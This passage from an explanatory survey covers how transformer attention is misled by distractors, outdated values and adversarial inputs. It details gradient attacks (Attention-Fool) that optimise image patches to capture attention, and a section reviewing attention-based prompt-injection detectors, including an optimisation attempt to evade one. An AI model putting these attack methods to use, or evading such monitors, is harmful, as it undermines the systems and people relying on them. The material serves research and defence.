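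The two models made different kinds of errors. Claude's evidence recall, the share of responses that cited the right record, fell to 0.889 along with its accuracy, as one would expect if it had retrieved the wrong record. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, but sometimes failed to return its value. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The characters are also famous, so a model may know from training that Stannis holds Dragonstone and answer correctly without finding the record, which could hide some of the harm.

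Ghaffari and colleagues ran a second, less controlled experiment. They inserted one fact into text from a novel, added several similarly phrased decoys with other values, and asked GPT-4o for the value that the context identified. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. All six wrong answers were decoy values from the passage, so the model was confusing items rather than inventing them.

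The fall from 100% to 80% shows much less, partly because it could be chance. Two errors spread at random over 20 trials would land in the same group of ten 47% of the time, and six errors spread at random over all 40 trials would all fall outside the ten shortest passages 15% of the time. Accuracy also did not fall further between 300 and 1,000 sentences. The researchers fitted their theorem's curve to the four points and got a base accuracy of 78%, far higher than guessing among several candidates would give. Because the passages grew longer while decoys were present throughout, the test cannot separate the effect of decoys from that of length.

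### "The key to the cabinets are"

Near-matches also occur naturally in ordinary grammar. In English, a verb agrees in number with its subject, so "The key to the cabinets are rusty" is wrong. People still produce such sentences, and when they read one, they slow down less at the verb than they do in "The key to the cabinet are rusty". Linguists call this agreement attraction, and they call the misleading noun, "cabinets", the attractor.

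Cue-based retrieval theory, which describes human memory in terms much like those of transformer attention, is a leading explanation of why readers sometimes miss the error in "the key to the cabinets are". *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) explains that, under this theory, people keep only a few items in focus and retrieve earlier words by matching cues from the current word against the features of all stored items at once. "Are" supplies two cues, subject and plural. "Key" matches only the first and "cabinets" only the second, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error. If the verb is "is", "key" matches both cues and "cabinets" matches neither, so "key" is clearly the better match.

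In this comparison, a query corresponds to the cues, a key to an item's features and a value to its content. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether matching and content are separate in language models. They replaced the value vectors of one prompt with those of another, leaving the queries and keys unchanged, and the models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt. The experiment did not include distractors. The comparison has limits, because in the theory people retrieve one item at a time, while an attention head mixes all the items, and even the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads.

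In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, Ryu and Lewis (2021) looked for attraction in GPT-2. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. In ungrammatical sentences, surprisal at the verb fell when a distractor noun matched the verb in number, just as people read such verbs faster. A head that tracks subjects also shifted some of its attention from the subject to the matching noun. This fits the idea of a near-match, but the shift did not cause the lower surprisal, because Ryu and Lewis measured attention from the verb, and GPT-2 predicts the verb before reading it.

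Timkey and Linzen built a model closer to the theory, a recurrent network with a single attention head. They measured the subject's share of the attention that fell on either the subject or the other noun. This share was only 0.53 to 0.56 in sentences without an attractor. It was lower when the other noun matched the verb in number, and also when that noun fitted the verb's meaning, as in "The drawer with the knife really cuts", where only the knife can cut. A noun that matched in both respects reduced the share by roughly the sum of the two effects. In GPT-2, by contrast, one head responded only to matching number and another only to matching meaning.

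Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, tested whether an attractor does more harm when its form could also be that of a subject. In "the statue in the elves' gardens", "gardens" could be the subject of another sentence, but the possessive "elves'" could not. Making "garden" plural lowered an English model's surprisal at a wrong plural verb by 2.0, while making "elf's" plural lowered it by only 0.5. Attention from the verb also became more dispersed in the first case but hardly changed in the second. The comparison is not quite even, because the sentences in which "elf's" was made plural already contained the plural "gardens", which may already have done most of the harm.

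In German, Russian and Turkish, the attention results were weak or inconclusive, which may be partly due to how attention was measured. Turk and Neu averaged attention across all heads in one layer of BERT-style models, which read a sentence in both directions. If only a few heads respond to an attractor, averaging will dilute their response. Even in the layers they chose, the subject was among the verb's five most-attended tokens only 48% to 69% of the time.

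The Russian sentences also separate resemblance in spelling from resemblance in grammatical number. The word for "of a party" is spelled like the word for "parties", and people make more agreement errors after this singular form than after the true plural "of parties". The Russian model's surprisal barely differed between the two. Because a key also reflects the surrounding words, context can remove an ambiguity that misleads people. Context could also help distinguish the shared surnames in Ghaffari and colleagues' records, whose overlap they measured only by spelling.

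Grammatical structure matters too. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven language models with 120 million to 4 billion parameters. In sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed", a plural attractor (here "posters") lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits on average, making it about five times as likely. All eleven models showed this effect, as people do. People also show it in relative clauses such as "the marines who the officer want to promote", but there the models disagreed with one another, and none reproduced the full human pattern. Von der Malsburg and Padó also point out that models may have learned attraction from errors in their training text. If so, a wrong verb can become more likely without any misdirected lookup.

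*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that language models make more verb agreement errors when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. But *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained a small transformer, with two layers and one head per layer, on template sentences. The model chose the right verb form more than 99% of the time with zero to three attractors. Blocking the single second-layer attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer. The model therefore relied on attention to find the subject, and training on this task was enough to keep attractors from interfering.

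### Distractors that a search would return

Many language-model applications search a collection of documents or past conversations and pass the results to the model. The search favors passages that share words or topics with the question, so the distractors that reach the model are already similar to the target. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that use long conversation histories, describes how to produce such distractors on purpose.

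They start from a conversation that contains evidence for the answer. A language model proposes new conversations, each with a different subject area, a different purpose and 5 to 10 keywords from the original. For example, a conversation about paying off a credit card might share "balance", "minimum" and "monthly" with one about a yoga program. A model then writes each conversation in full under three constraints:

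- The shared keywords must appear naturally.
- Vocabulary from the new subject must dominate, so that the different purpose is obvious.
- The text must neither copy nor contradict the evidence.

The first constraint makes the conversation likely to turn up in a search, and the third keeps the question answerable. The benchmark mixes these strong distractors with weak ones, which are conversations from unrelated domains, and sorts the whole history by date.

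To measure the distractors' harm separately from search errors, Qing and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models all the evidence and added distractors in random order. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with an answer written from the evidence alone. The table shows the scores with ten added conversations.

| Model | Weak distractors | Strong distractors |
|---|---|---|
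| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 |

Strong distractors harmed every model more, and the smallest most. The distance from 100 is a less reliable measure of harm. For the condition without distractors, the researchers lightly paraphrased the reference answer instead of having the model write a new one, so part of the distance may be the ordinary difference between two answers to the same open-ended question.

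Other comparisons also find that distractors resembling the right item do more harm, but the size of the effect varies. In *MUDDLE*, on-topic documents hurt GPT-5-mini more than random documents of the same length did, and the random documents left accuracy near its level without distractors. The effect was small and varied between models. *UNREAL* (2026) used NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few words with the needle, and always kept the relevant passage in the input. Distractors chosen by a search did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number grew. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted question-distractor pairs by similarity and found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning was probably a response to the distractors' content. But the comparison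 was across different questions, and questions that attract similar passages may be harder for other reasons.

A shared topic thus did harm in these tests but not in the test with 300 records. The questions may account for the difference. "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" names a person and an attribute, and a record about a river matches neither. A request to turn months of conversations about debt into a plan names no single record, so the model has to select evidence largely by topic and vocabulary, and a strong distractor shares both. On this reading, no kind of resemblance is the most harmful in every task, and a distractor does most harm when it matches the features in the question that identify the target.

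## Can an input be optimised to capture attention?

An input can be optimised to capture attention, at least in images. Starting from random pixels, an optimiser can produce a small square whose key draws attention from across the picture. One such square, covering less than 1% of the image, made an object detector miss nearly everything outside it. Text is harder to optimise, and the evidence that attacks on text work through attention is weaker.

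### From choosing to searching

Ghaffari and colleagues chose records with the target's surname by hand, without computing attention scores. Someone with access to the model's weights can instead compute a chosen key's score and the gradient of that score, which shows how to change each number in the input to raise the score fastest. Many small changes of this kind produce an input that may look like noise to a person. Its key doesn't have to resemble the target's, as long as it matches the queries.

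Images suit this method because pixel values can change gradually. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square as a token. It usually has no mask, so a single square's key can compete for attention from every query.

### How Attention-Fool works

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, introduced a family of such attacks called Attention-Fool. The attacker knows the model's weights and may fill a fixed patch of the image with any pixels. An ordinary patch attack adjusts these pixels to increase the classification error. But when softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few tokens, small changes in the scores barely move the weights. In most of the layers they examined, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the part that runs through the values.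 The ordinary attack therefore mostly changes what the patch passes on and does little to increase the attention the patch receives.

Attention-Fool avoids this problem by working on the scores before softmax. For one head in one layer, its loss is the average score between all n queries and the patch's key, i:

L = (s₁ᵢ + s₂ᵢ + … + sₙᵢ) / n

The optimizer maximizes this number. Lovisotto and colleagues combine the heads of a layer by taking the logarithm of the sum of exp(L) over the heads, then combine the layers the same way. The largest terms dominate this smooth maximum, so the optimizer can concentrate on the most vulnerable heads instead of shifting all of them slightly. A variant of the loss counts only the query of the class token, an extra token that collects information for the classification.

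Scores in some heads are naturally much larger than in others, so the loss first divides each head's queries and keys by their average length. One of the models had an accuracy under attack of 0.1% with this step and 81.6% without it.

### Why unbounded dot products help the attacker

The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Making a key longer can therefore raise its score, as can aligning it more closely with the queries, and nothing in the formula limits its length.

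Lovisotto and colleagues studied this in a simplified head. Each token vector has d random components with mean μ and variance 1. The head multiplies the vector by w to get the key and by −w to get the query. If the attacker shifts every component of one token by ε in the right direction, its score with a typical query rises by about

w² · μ · ε · √d

The researchers measured how large ε must be for at least 95% of the queries to give the attacked key at least 99% of their attention. The required shift shrank as w, d or μ increased, as the formula suggests.

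The mean μ matters because it separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving one key toward them raises its score with every query. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries would move it further from others.

Trained models resemble the vulnerable case. In the first layer of a randomly initialized model, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by at most a factor of 0.80. After training, the maximum was 61 in one vision transformer and 175 in another.

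### Results on image classifiers

The main test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. The patch filled the top left square, a single token covering 0.5% of a standard image or 0.17% of a larger one. In the table, ViT and DeiT are two families of vision transformer, and T and B stand for their tiny and base sizes.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary loss | Attention loss added |
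|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The ordinary loss alone causes most of the drop in accuracy here, because these attacks also use momentum, which averages the gradient over several steps. Without momentum, adding the attention loss made a bigger difference on standard ViT-B, lowering accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. The attack was weaker when the patch shrank to 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of a token's area, with ViT-B still classifying 50.1% of images correctly.

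The attention loss did not consistently help when the attacker wanted the model to predict a particular wrong class. On ViT-B, the success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6%. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the two losses may need a different balance in this setting. Another possible reason is that a high attention score only determines how much weight the patch's value gets, and the value must still contain evidence for the chosen class.

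### DETR and the token-replacement test

The attack was most effective on DETR, an object detector. DETR's convolutional network converts the image into a grid of features, and its transformer treats each cell as a token. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted one cell among at least 625, and only in the first attention layer. They optimized the patch to make DETR miss objects, and excluded boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the results reflect harm elsewhere in the image.

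A patch affects several grid cells, since each cell draws on a wide area of the image. To test whether the targeted cell was responsible, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They replaced that cell's features with those from the same image without the patch and left the other cells unchanged. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and locating them accurately, for patches of 64 by 64 pixels on 100 images. R50 and R101 are DETR versions with a smaller and a larger convolutional network.

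| Detector | No patch | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, cell restored | Both losses | Both losses, cell restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 39.0 | 21.0 | 51.9 |
| R50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 52.9 |
| R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 2.1 | 48.9 |
| R101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 4.2 | 56.6 |

When the attack included the attention loss, restoring one cell undid at least 89% of the damage. With the ordinary loss, it undid at most 22%, so that damage must come largely from other cells. The attention loss therefore both strengthens the attack and concentrates the damage in the token whose key it targets.

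However, the test does not fully isolate the key. DETR computes the key and the value from the same features, so restoring the cell restored both. A separate result supports the attention explanation more directly. When the optimizer used only the attention loss and ignored the detector's output, R101 still fell to 2.1. The attention loss alone was less effective with patches of 48 by 48 pixels, where it was no better than the ordinary loss on R50 and worse on the version with a finer grid.

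### Attacks on perception since 2025

Newer attacks need no visible patch. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, change every pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Their loss ignores the detector's output and pushes the scores of queries at detected objects toward a corrupted pattern. They tried four patterns on DETR, whose mean average precision on 5,000 ordinary images was 42.1:

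| Corrupted pattern | Precision |
|---|---|
| All scores equal | 0.97 |
| Order of the scores reversed | 1.28 |
| Highest score moved to the least-attended key, the rest equal | 2.48 |
| Scores shuffled among the keys | 2.58 |

Random noise of the same strength left precision at 39.9. The most damaging pattern spreads attention evenly rather than concentrating it on one key, an extreme form of the dispersion that long inputs cause. As in Attention-Fool, attacking before softmax was important, since the same attack on the attention weights left precision at 7.96.

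These results don't establish that attention caused the failures. Changing the image alters the features and values as well as the attention, and Jayasundara and colleagues did not restore the original attention to see whether detection recovered. Their random-noise control rules out only the size of the change as an explanation.

Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads from a few locations it selects. One key cannot capture every query, because most queries never read from its location. But the weights on the selected locations still sum to one, and Jayasundara and colleagues could corrupt these weights. Their attack reduced precision from 56.8 to 1.44 on one such detector, which computes attention weights from the query alone, without a dot product with a key.

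Researchers have also attacked models that combine images and text. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) alters an image so that a vision-language model's response depends more on the image and less on the user's words. The same image can produce the attacker's chosen response to questions the attacker has not seen. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) targets models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its loss rewards an increase in attention from the relevant words of the instruction to the patch, and requires this increase to exceed the increase for any other image region by a set margin. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), optimised patches received most of the attention from the instruction's words in the first layer of OpenVLA, an open robot model, while random patches barely changed where that attention went.

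### Does normalizing queries and keys limit the attack?

Many recent transformers normalize queries and keys before comparing them. *ViT-5* (2026) uses this method in a vision transformer, mainly because it makes training more stable. In its basic form, normalization fixes the length of every query and key, so an attacker can no longer raise a score by lengthening the key, but can still raise it by aligning the key's direction more closely with the queries.

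The normalization in *ViT-5* gives a vector with 64 components a length of 8, before any learned rescaling. Dividing the dot product of a query and key by √64 then gives a score of 8 times the cosine of the angle between them, so no score can exceed 8. But if an image has 196 tokens and the attacked key points exactly along a query while the other 195 keys score 0, the attacked key still receives 94% of that query's attention. The cap therefore makes complete capture harder, particularly with many tokens, but doesn't rule it out.

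Some evidence suggests that normalization helps against other attacks. *QUEST* (2026) normalizes only the keys, and a small vision transformer using this method was more accurate under four kinds of attack than one using standard attention. These attacks change pixels to cause misclassification and do not target attention scores, so the result doesn't show how well the method would resist Attention-Fool. Normalizing keys would not help against the attack on deformable attention, whose weights do not depend on keys.

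### Why text is harder

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, such as a slight adjustment to a pixel. Replacing one text token with another is a large jump between two vectors, so the gradient at the old vector may be a poor predictor of the score at the new one. Search methods for text therefore use gradients only to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each candidate. Text also offers less to adjust, since each token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, while a 16 by 16 pixel colour patch contains 768 numbers in a single token. If the text must also look normal to a reader, most choices are unusable.

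The image results suggest how much weaker an attack could be without a smooth gradient. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested a random patch search that uses no gradients, ViT-B kept an accuracy of 49.8%.

In *Adversarial Lens*, Dhole (2025) took replacement tokens from inside the model instead of searching for them. Dhole passed arguments on controversial topics through Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, used a small trained converter to read a predicted token from an intermediate layer, and replaced the original token in the text with the predicted one. In one example, inserting "disinformation" changed the model's rating of an argument. A second version let the model rewrite everything after the inserted token, which kept the text grammatical but could change its meaning.

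Dhole tested whether the same model could still tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. Accuracy fell from 42% to 34% when the model had only a few examples to follow, and from 60% to 57% after fine-tuning. With 75 test cases, these drops are about six answers and two answers. Some choices of layer and position raised accuracy, and some replacements broke the grammar. Dhole reports no comparison with random replacements, so any odd word might have done similar harm. The results show that a model's internal predictions can supply disruptive words, but not that those words capture attention, because the method doesn't maximize attention to the inserted token.

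### Detecting injected text by a shift of attention

Text written by hand rather than optimised can also divert attention. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model has to process, such as an email to summarise. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) found that some heads then attend less to the user's instruction and more to the injected one, a shift called the distraction effect. It was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

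Their detector adds up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the words of the user's instruction. It averages this sum over a few selected heads and flags the input if the result, called the focus score, is low. They chose these heads using 30 random sentences, with and without a simple injected command. They kept a head only if its average attention to the instruction differed between the two sets by more than four times the sum of the two sets' standard deviations. In Llama-3-8B, about three of the 1,024 heads qualified.

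Hung and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five open models, the detector scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts. Using every head in Llama-3-8B instead of the selected few lowered the detector's score on one collection from 0.986 to 0.821.

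Attention Tracker did much worse on models acting as agents, which read long outputs from tools such as banking software. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) confirmed the average of 0.97 on short prompts but found only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. In one model, 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during these attacks. Attention Tracker discards such heads because it is based on the assumption that attention to the instruction falls.

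Kawasaki and Lee's own classifier uses all heads and learns for each head which direction of change indicates an attack. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when they trained it on other AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when they trained it on other data. They had just 51 AgentDojo samples, so these figures are imprecise.

Instructions in external material can be legitimate, as when a grammar tool tells a writing assistant to simplify a sentence. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on attention from all heads to distinguish conflicting instructions from helpful ones and from plain information. It made almost no errors on their test set. In the same test, Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of the conflicting instructions that came directly from users, depending on the subject area. It raised false alarms in at most 2% of harmless cases, so a less strict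 threshold would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

Jia and colleagues also searched for injected text that would both control the model and evade their classifier. After 50 steps of optimization per example, the classifier missed slightly more attacks, but far fewer of the attacks still controlled the model. A longer search might find a better compromise.

A shift of attention seems to be a more reliable sign that a model will follow an injection than that one is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks for each. The tracker scored 0.949 and 0.887 on attacks that succeeded, but only 0.691 and 0.636 on those that failed. The successful attacks may also have differed in wording or length, so this correlation does not show that the shift caused the models to follow the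 injections.

Attention to injected text can be useful. *Heads of Security* (2026) added learned gates that control how much each head attends to untrusted text. Most heads learned to attend to it less, but a minority learned to attend to it more. These heads appeared to help the model recognize and report the injection.

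## What happens when the same key appears more than once?

When an input gives one key several values in turn, language models often return an old value instead of the current one. In tests from 2025, the accuracy of many models fell to zero by 400 updates. Some newer reasoning models made no errors in a simpler test with 256 old values, so using attention does not make this failure inevitable.

### A stream of updates

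Consider a longer list of phone extensions, in which people change offices:

Anna 5, Ben 2, Anna 8, Cara 7, Anna 4, Ben 6, Anna 3

Suppose a prompt lists Anna's extension as 5, 8 and 4, then updates it to 3, and asks for her current extension. The answer is 3, and the three old values are distractors. An induction head that matches only on the preceding name gives each of the four values a quarter of its attention weight. Attention that returned only the latest exact match would give 3.

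Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Context Changes* that if a key has m values in random order and their scores don't depend on that order, the chance of selecting the latest is exactly 1/m. If there are 99 old values and all scores are otherwise equal, information about order must add 4.6 to the latest value's score for that value to receive half the weight.

### The PI-LLM test

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test called PI-LLM from such streams. The keys are category names, such as "visual art" and "tools", and the values are words from those categories. The main experiment has 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each. The updates come in random order, except that the same key never appears twice in a row. The model then has to give the latest value of every key, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. The models, all available by May 2025, ranged from a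 Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with more than 600 billion, and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The medium-sized and large models started at 100%. By 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to 0%, while the large ones still had relatively high accuracy. A model that ignored order would score 33% with three updates and 1% with 100. The models that started at 100% must therefore have been using order, but order helped them less as old values accumulated.

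When a key had been updated only a few times, most wrong answers were values it had held shortly before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong answers were older values. At the highest update counts, models increasingly returned words that had never appeared in the stream, along with some of the key's earliest values. Confusion with old values therefore explains the errors at low update counts better than the collapse at the highest counts.

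More updates also make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun left the stream unchanged and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked about two keys, but less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. Neither input length nor the number of old values per key can explain this drop, because both stayed the same. Answering many questions at once seems to be difficult in itself, so the main results probably overstate how often a model would fail on a single question.

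Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun made each value longer by joining several words. With 20 updates per key, no model reached 40% on ten-word values. Wang and Sun interpret all these declines as signs of one limited capacity, similar to human working memory. But a longer value also gives a model more chances to make a copying error. A model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-word value right only 35% of the time, even if the key had no old values.

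### Telling the model to forget

Telling models to ignore old values helped little. Late in the stream, Wang and Sun instructed them to forget all previous updates to a particular key. At 100 updates, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and lowered it for GPT-4.1 mini. Wrong answers now clustered among the values just before the instruction. Following the instruction perfectly would still not have solved the task, because more updates came after it and most of those were soon out of date too.

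Mentioning an old value to dismiss it can also make a model more likely to return it. Guo and colleagues added a sentence to 600 conversations saying that an earlier preference was no longer current. The open model Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value 14.8% of the time when this sentence came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came 2 to 8 messages before. GPT-4o never returned an old value in either version.

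Wang and Sun had more success with a fake ending. Before the last 120 updates, they inserted a question about the current values, an invented reply and a new user message that introduced the remaining updates as a fresh task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates per key as it previously had with 30 to 45. This suggests that a model can use a clear boundary in the conversation to discount everything before it, but that includes any earlier information that is still current.

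In three of four comparisons, a version of the model that wrote out its reasoning did no better than the ordinary version. Models could correctly write that the answer was at the end of the stream and still fail to return it.

### Recalling the first value or the latest

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories disturb recall of newer ones, and retroactive interference when newer memories disturb recall of older ones. Suppose Anna's extension changed to 8 and later changed again. Giving 8 as her current extension would be proactive interference, while giving it as her original extension would be retroactive interference.

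*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested how well 39 models recall a key's first and latest values, using identical streams and changing only the question. Each of 46 keys appeared between 3 and 300 times. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

Each model's score on a question is the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale, and the maximum is about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, by 69.5 points on average. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 1.73, meaning the average gap was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the gaps. The difference was small for Claude 4.5 Opus, which scored 178 on the first value and 170 on the latest.

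People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new material interfering with old more than old interferes with new, although long practice with the old material can change this. Chattaraj and Raj took this finding from earlier research and did not test people themselves. Wang and Sun also cite memory experiments in which people's accuracy levels off as old values accumulate, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. The comparison is loose because a person has to remember the list, while a model can still attend to every entry.

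Chattaraj and Raj also sorted about 15,000 wrong answers, including some from 15 further models with incomplete results.

| Type of wrong answer | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value returned | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value absent from the input | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| An almost correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

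When models were asked for a key's latest value and answered incorrectly, they nearly always gave an old value of that key. A language model used as a judge found no sign of doubt in more than 97% of all wrong responses, so a user would have little warning that an answer was out of date.

The large share of missing values is harder to attribute to old values, because a model that has to list 46 answers may also stop early or break the required format. With 200 or more values per key, accuracy on the latest value tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the random stream. If the 46 lookups failed independently at a steady rate, a model's accuracy would cluster around one level. The lookups in a response therefore seem to succeed or fail together.

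Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers favour early tokens because every later token can attend to them. They did not measure attention, and the wrong answers only partly support this explanation. When the model was asked for the latest of three values for a key, its wrong answers came mainly from early in the stream. With many values per key, the average position of the wrong answers was near the middle, as it would be if the model chose among the old values at random.

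The evidence on model size is mixed. In Chattaraj and Raj's comparison, size explained 49% of the variation in scores for the first value but only 6% for the latest, and the second relationship was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun had earlier analyzed 30 open models and found that larger ones resist interference from old values better, with size and context length together explaining 26% of the variation. The newer result depends on guesses about the sizes of commercial models. For example, it lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters, and such errors could hide a real relationship.

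Some individual scores also look unreliable. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for the first value, even though their accuracies with 300 values were 38% and 100%, respectively. For the latest value, o1 and o4-mini both scored 22.0, which is what a model would get if it were always right with three values and always wrong with ten or more. Such a sudden drop may be due to unusable output rather than a failed lookup.

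### Do models prefer recent matches?

Induction heads don't necessarily favour early entries. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* found a slight preference for later ones in a small model with two attention layers. The test used sequences of the form "A B … A C … A", with random tokens in between, and averaged the results over 2,000 samples. When both earlier A's were far from the last one, the model gave B and C about the same probability. When the second A was within four tokens of the last one, C became more likely, and the induction head attended to it slightly more than to B.

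The preference remained after the author removed the model's position encoding. The author tentatively attributes it to the first layer, where most heads average over all the tokens so far. An average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few, so the length of these averages carries information about position. If this is the cause, the preference should be weak in long inputs, because an average over 1,010 tokens is only about 0.5% shorter than one over 1,000.

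Larger models differ in which occurrence they favour. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, repeated one random "anchor" token 3 to 40 times, with different random tokens after each occurrence, and ended the prompt with the anchor again. They measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed the anchor, averaged over thousands of prompts so that the particular tokens would not matter. Mistral-7B favoured tokens from late in the prompt. Gemma-2-9B favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention, favoured the beginning. The probabilities were often tiny, around 0.3% per token for Llama-3.1-8B with three repetitions, so these preferences may not hold when a model is explicitly asked for the latest value.

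In a second experiment, a different token came before the anchor each time. The prompt might contain "B A H", "C A F" and "X A M" far apart and end with "X A", where the right continuation is M. Four transformers and one recurrent model usually gave the right token the highest probability, though the tokens that had followed the anchor elsewhere in the prompt also became somewhat more likely. One extra token of context can therefore distinguish keys that would otherwise be identical. When Bajaj and colleagues disabled the heads that behaved most like induction heads, the transformers often spread their probability more evenly over the competing continuations.

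### Why a recency preference is not enough

Attention can favor recent entries too weakly to prevent interference from old ones. Suppose each of Anna's extensions scores 0.1 higher than the one before it. The latest has the highest score, but it receives only 14% of the weight with 10 old values and 9.5% with 100. For the latest to receive at least half the weight regardless of the number of old values, each extension would have to score at least ln 2, or about 0.7, higher than the one before it.

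A model that always copied the value with the most attention would still be right in this example. But scores also vary with the surrounding text, which can easily erase a lead of 0.1, especially when there are many old values. The most recent old values are the most likely to outscore the latest value because their scores are already close to its score.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly changed the value of one variable and asked Qwen2.5-7B for its current value. Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of that variable. The most recent old value accounted for more of these errors than random choice would predict, and the first value never appeared.

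| Old values in the input | Old-value errors that returned the most recent one | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 25% |
| 8 | 44% | 12.5% |

This agrees with Wang and Sun's results for small numbers of updates, but not with the early-value errors that Chattaraj and Raj observed. The tests differ in several ways, including whether the model is asked about one key or 46, so they do not show that models have the same bias on every task.

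Position encoding does not guarantee even a weak preference for recent entries. With the common rotary method, the score of an otherwise identical key rises and falls with distance as a sum of waves. In an example from Guo and colleagues with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens, a current value one token back has odds of 6 to 1 over an old value five tokens back. If both move five tokens further away, the odds reverse. A trained head combines many waves and can still learn to favour recent entries over a limited range.

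If narrow margins decide the answer, small numerical errors should sometimes change it. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested this indirectly by storing model weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. With 64 updates to one attribute, such as a person's mood or occupation, Qwen2.5-7B was right 81.0% of the time at 16-bit precision and 68.3% at 4-bit. Two other models also got worse, and across all three the share of trials answered with an old value rose from 21.5% to 24.6%. The study did not measure attention scores, and accuracy did not fall when the values were numbers, so narrow margins are only one possible explanation.

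Accuracy depends on more than the number of old values. In Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's short prompts, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at or above 96% with up to 32 updates. In Guo and colleagues' test, which surrounded the updates with unrelated lines, the same model scored only 38% to 51% with eight old values. Its accuracy was lowest in the longest prompts, even though it was almost always right in prompts of the same length without old values. Length thus seems to worsen the competition between old and new values.

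### What newer models change

Guo and colleagues also wrote long conversations that changed one identifier, such as a meeting room or a delivery route, up to 256 times. Each model answered 36 questions on the conversations with 256 changes. The table shows how many answers gave the current value and how many gave an old one.

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
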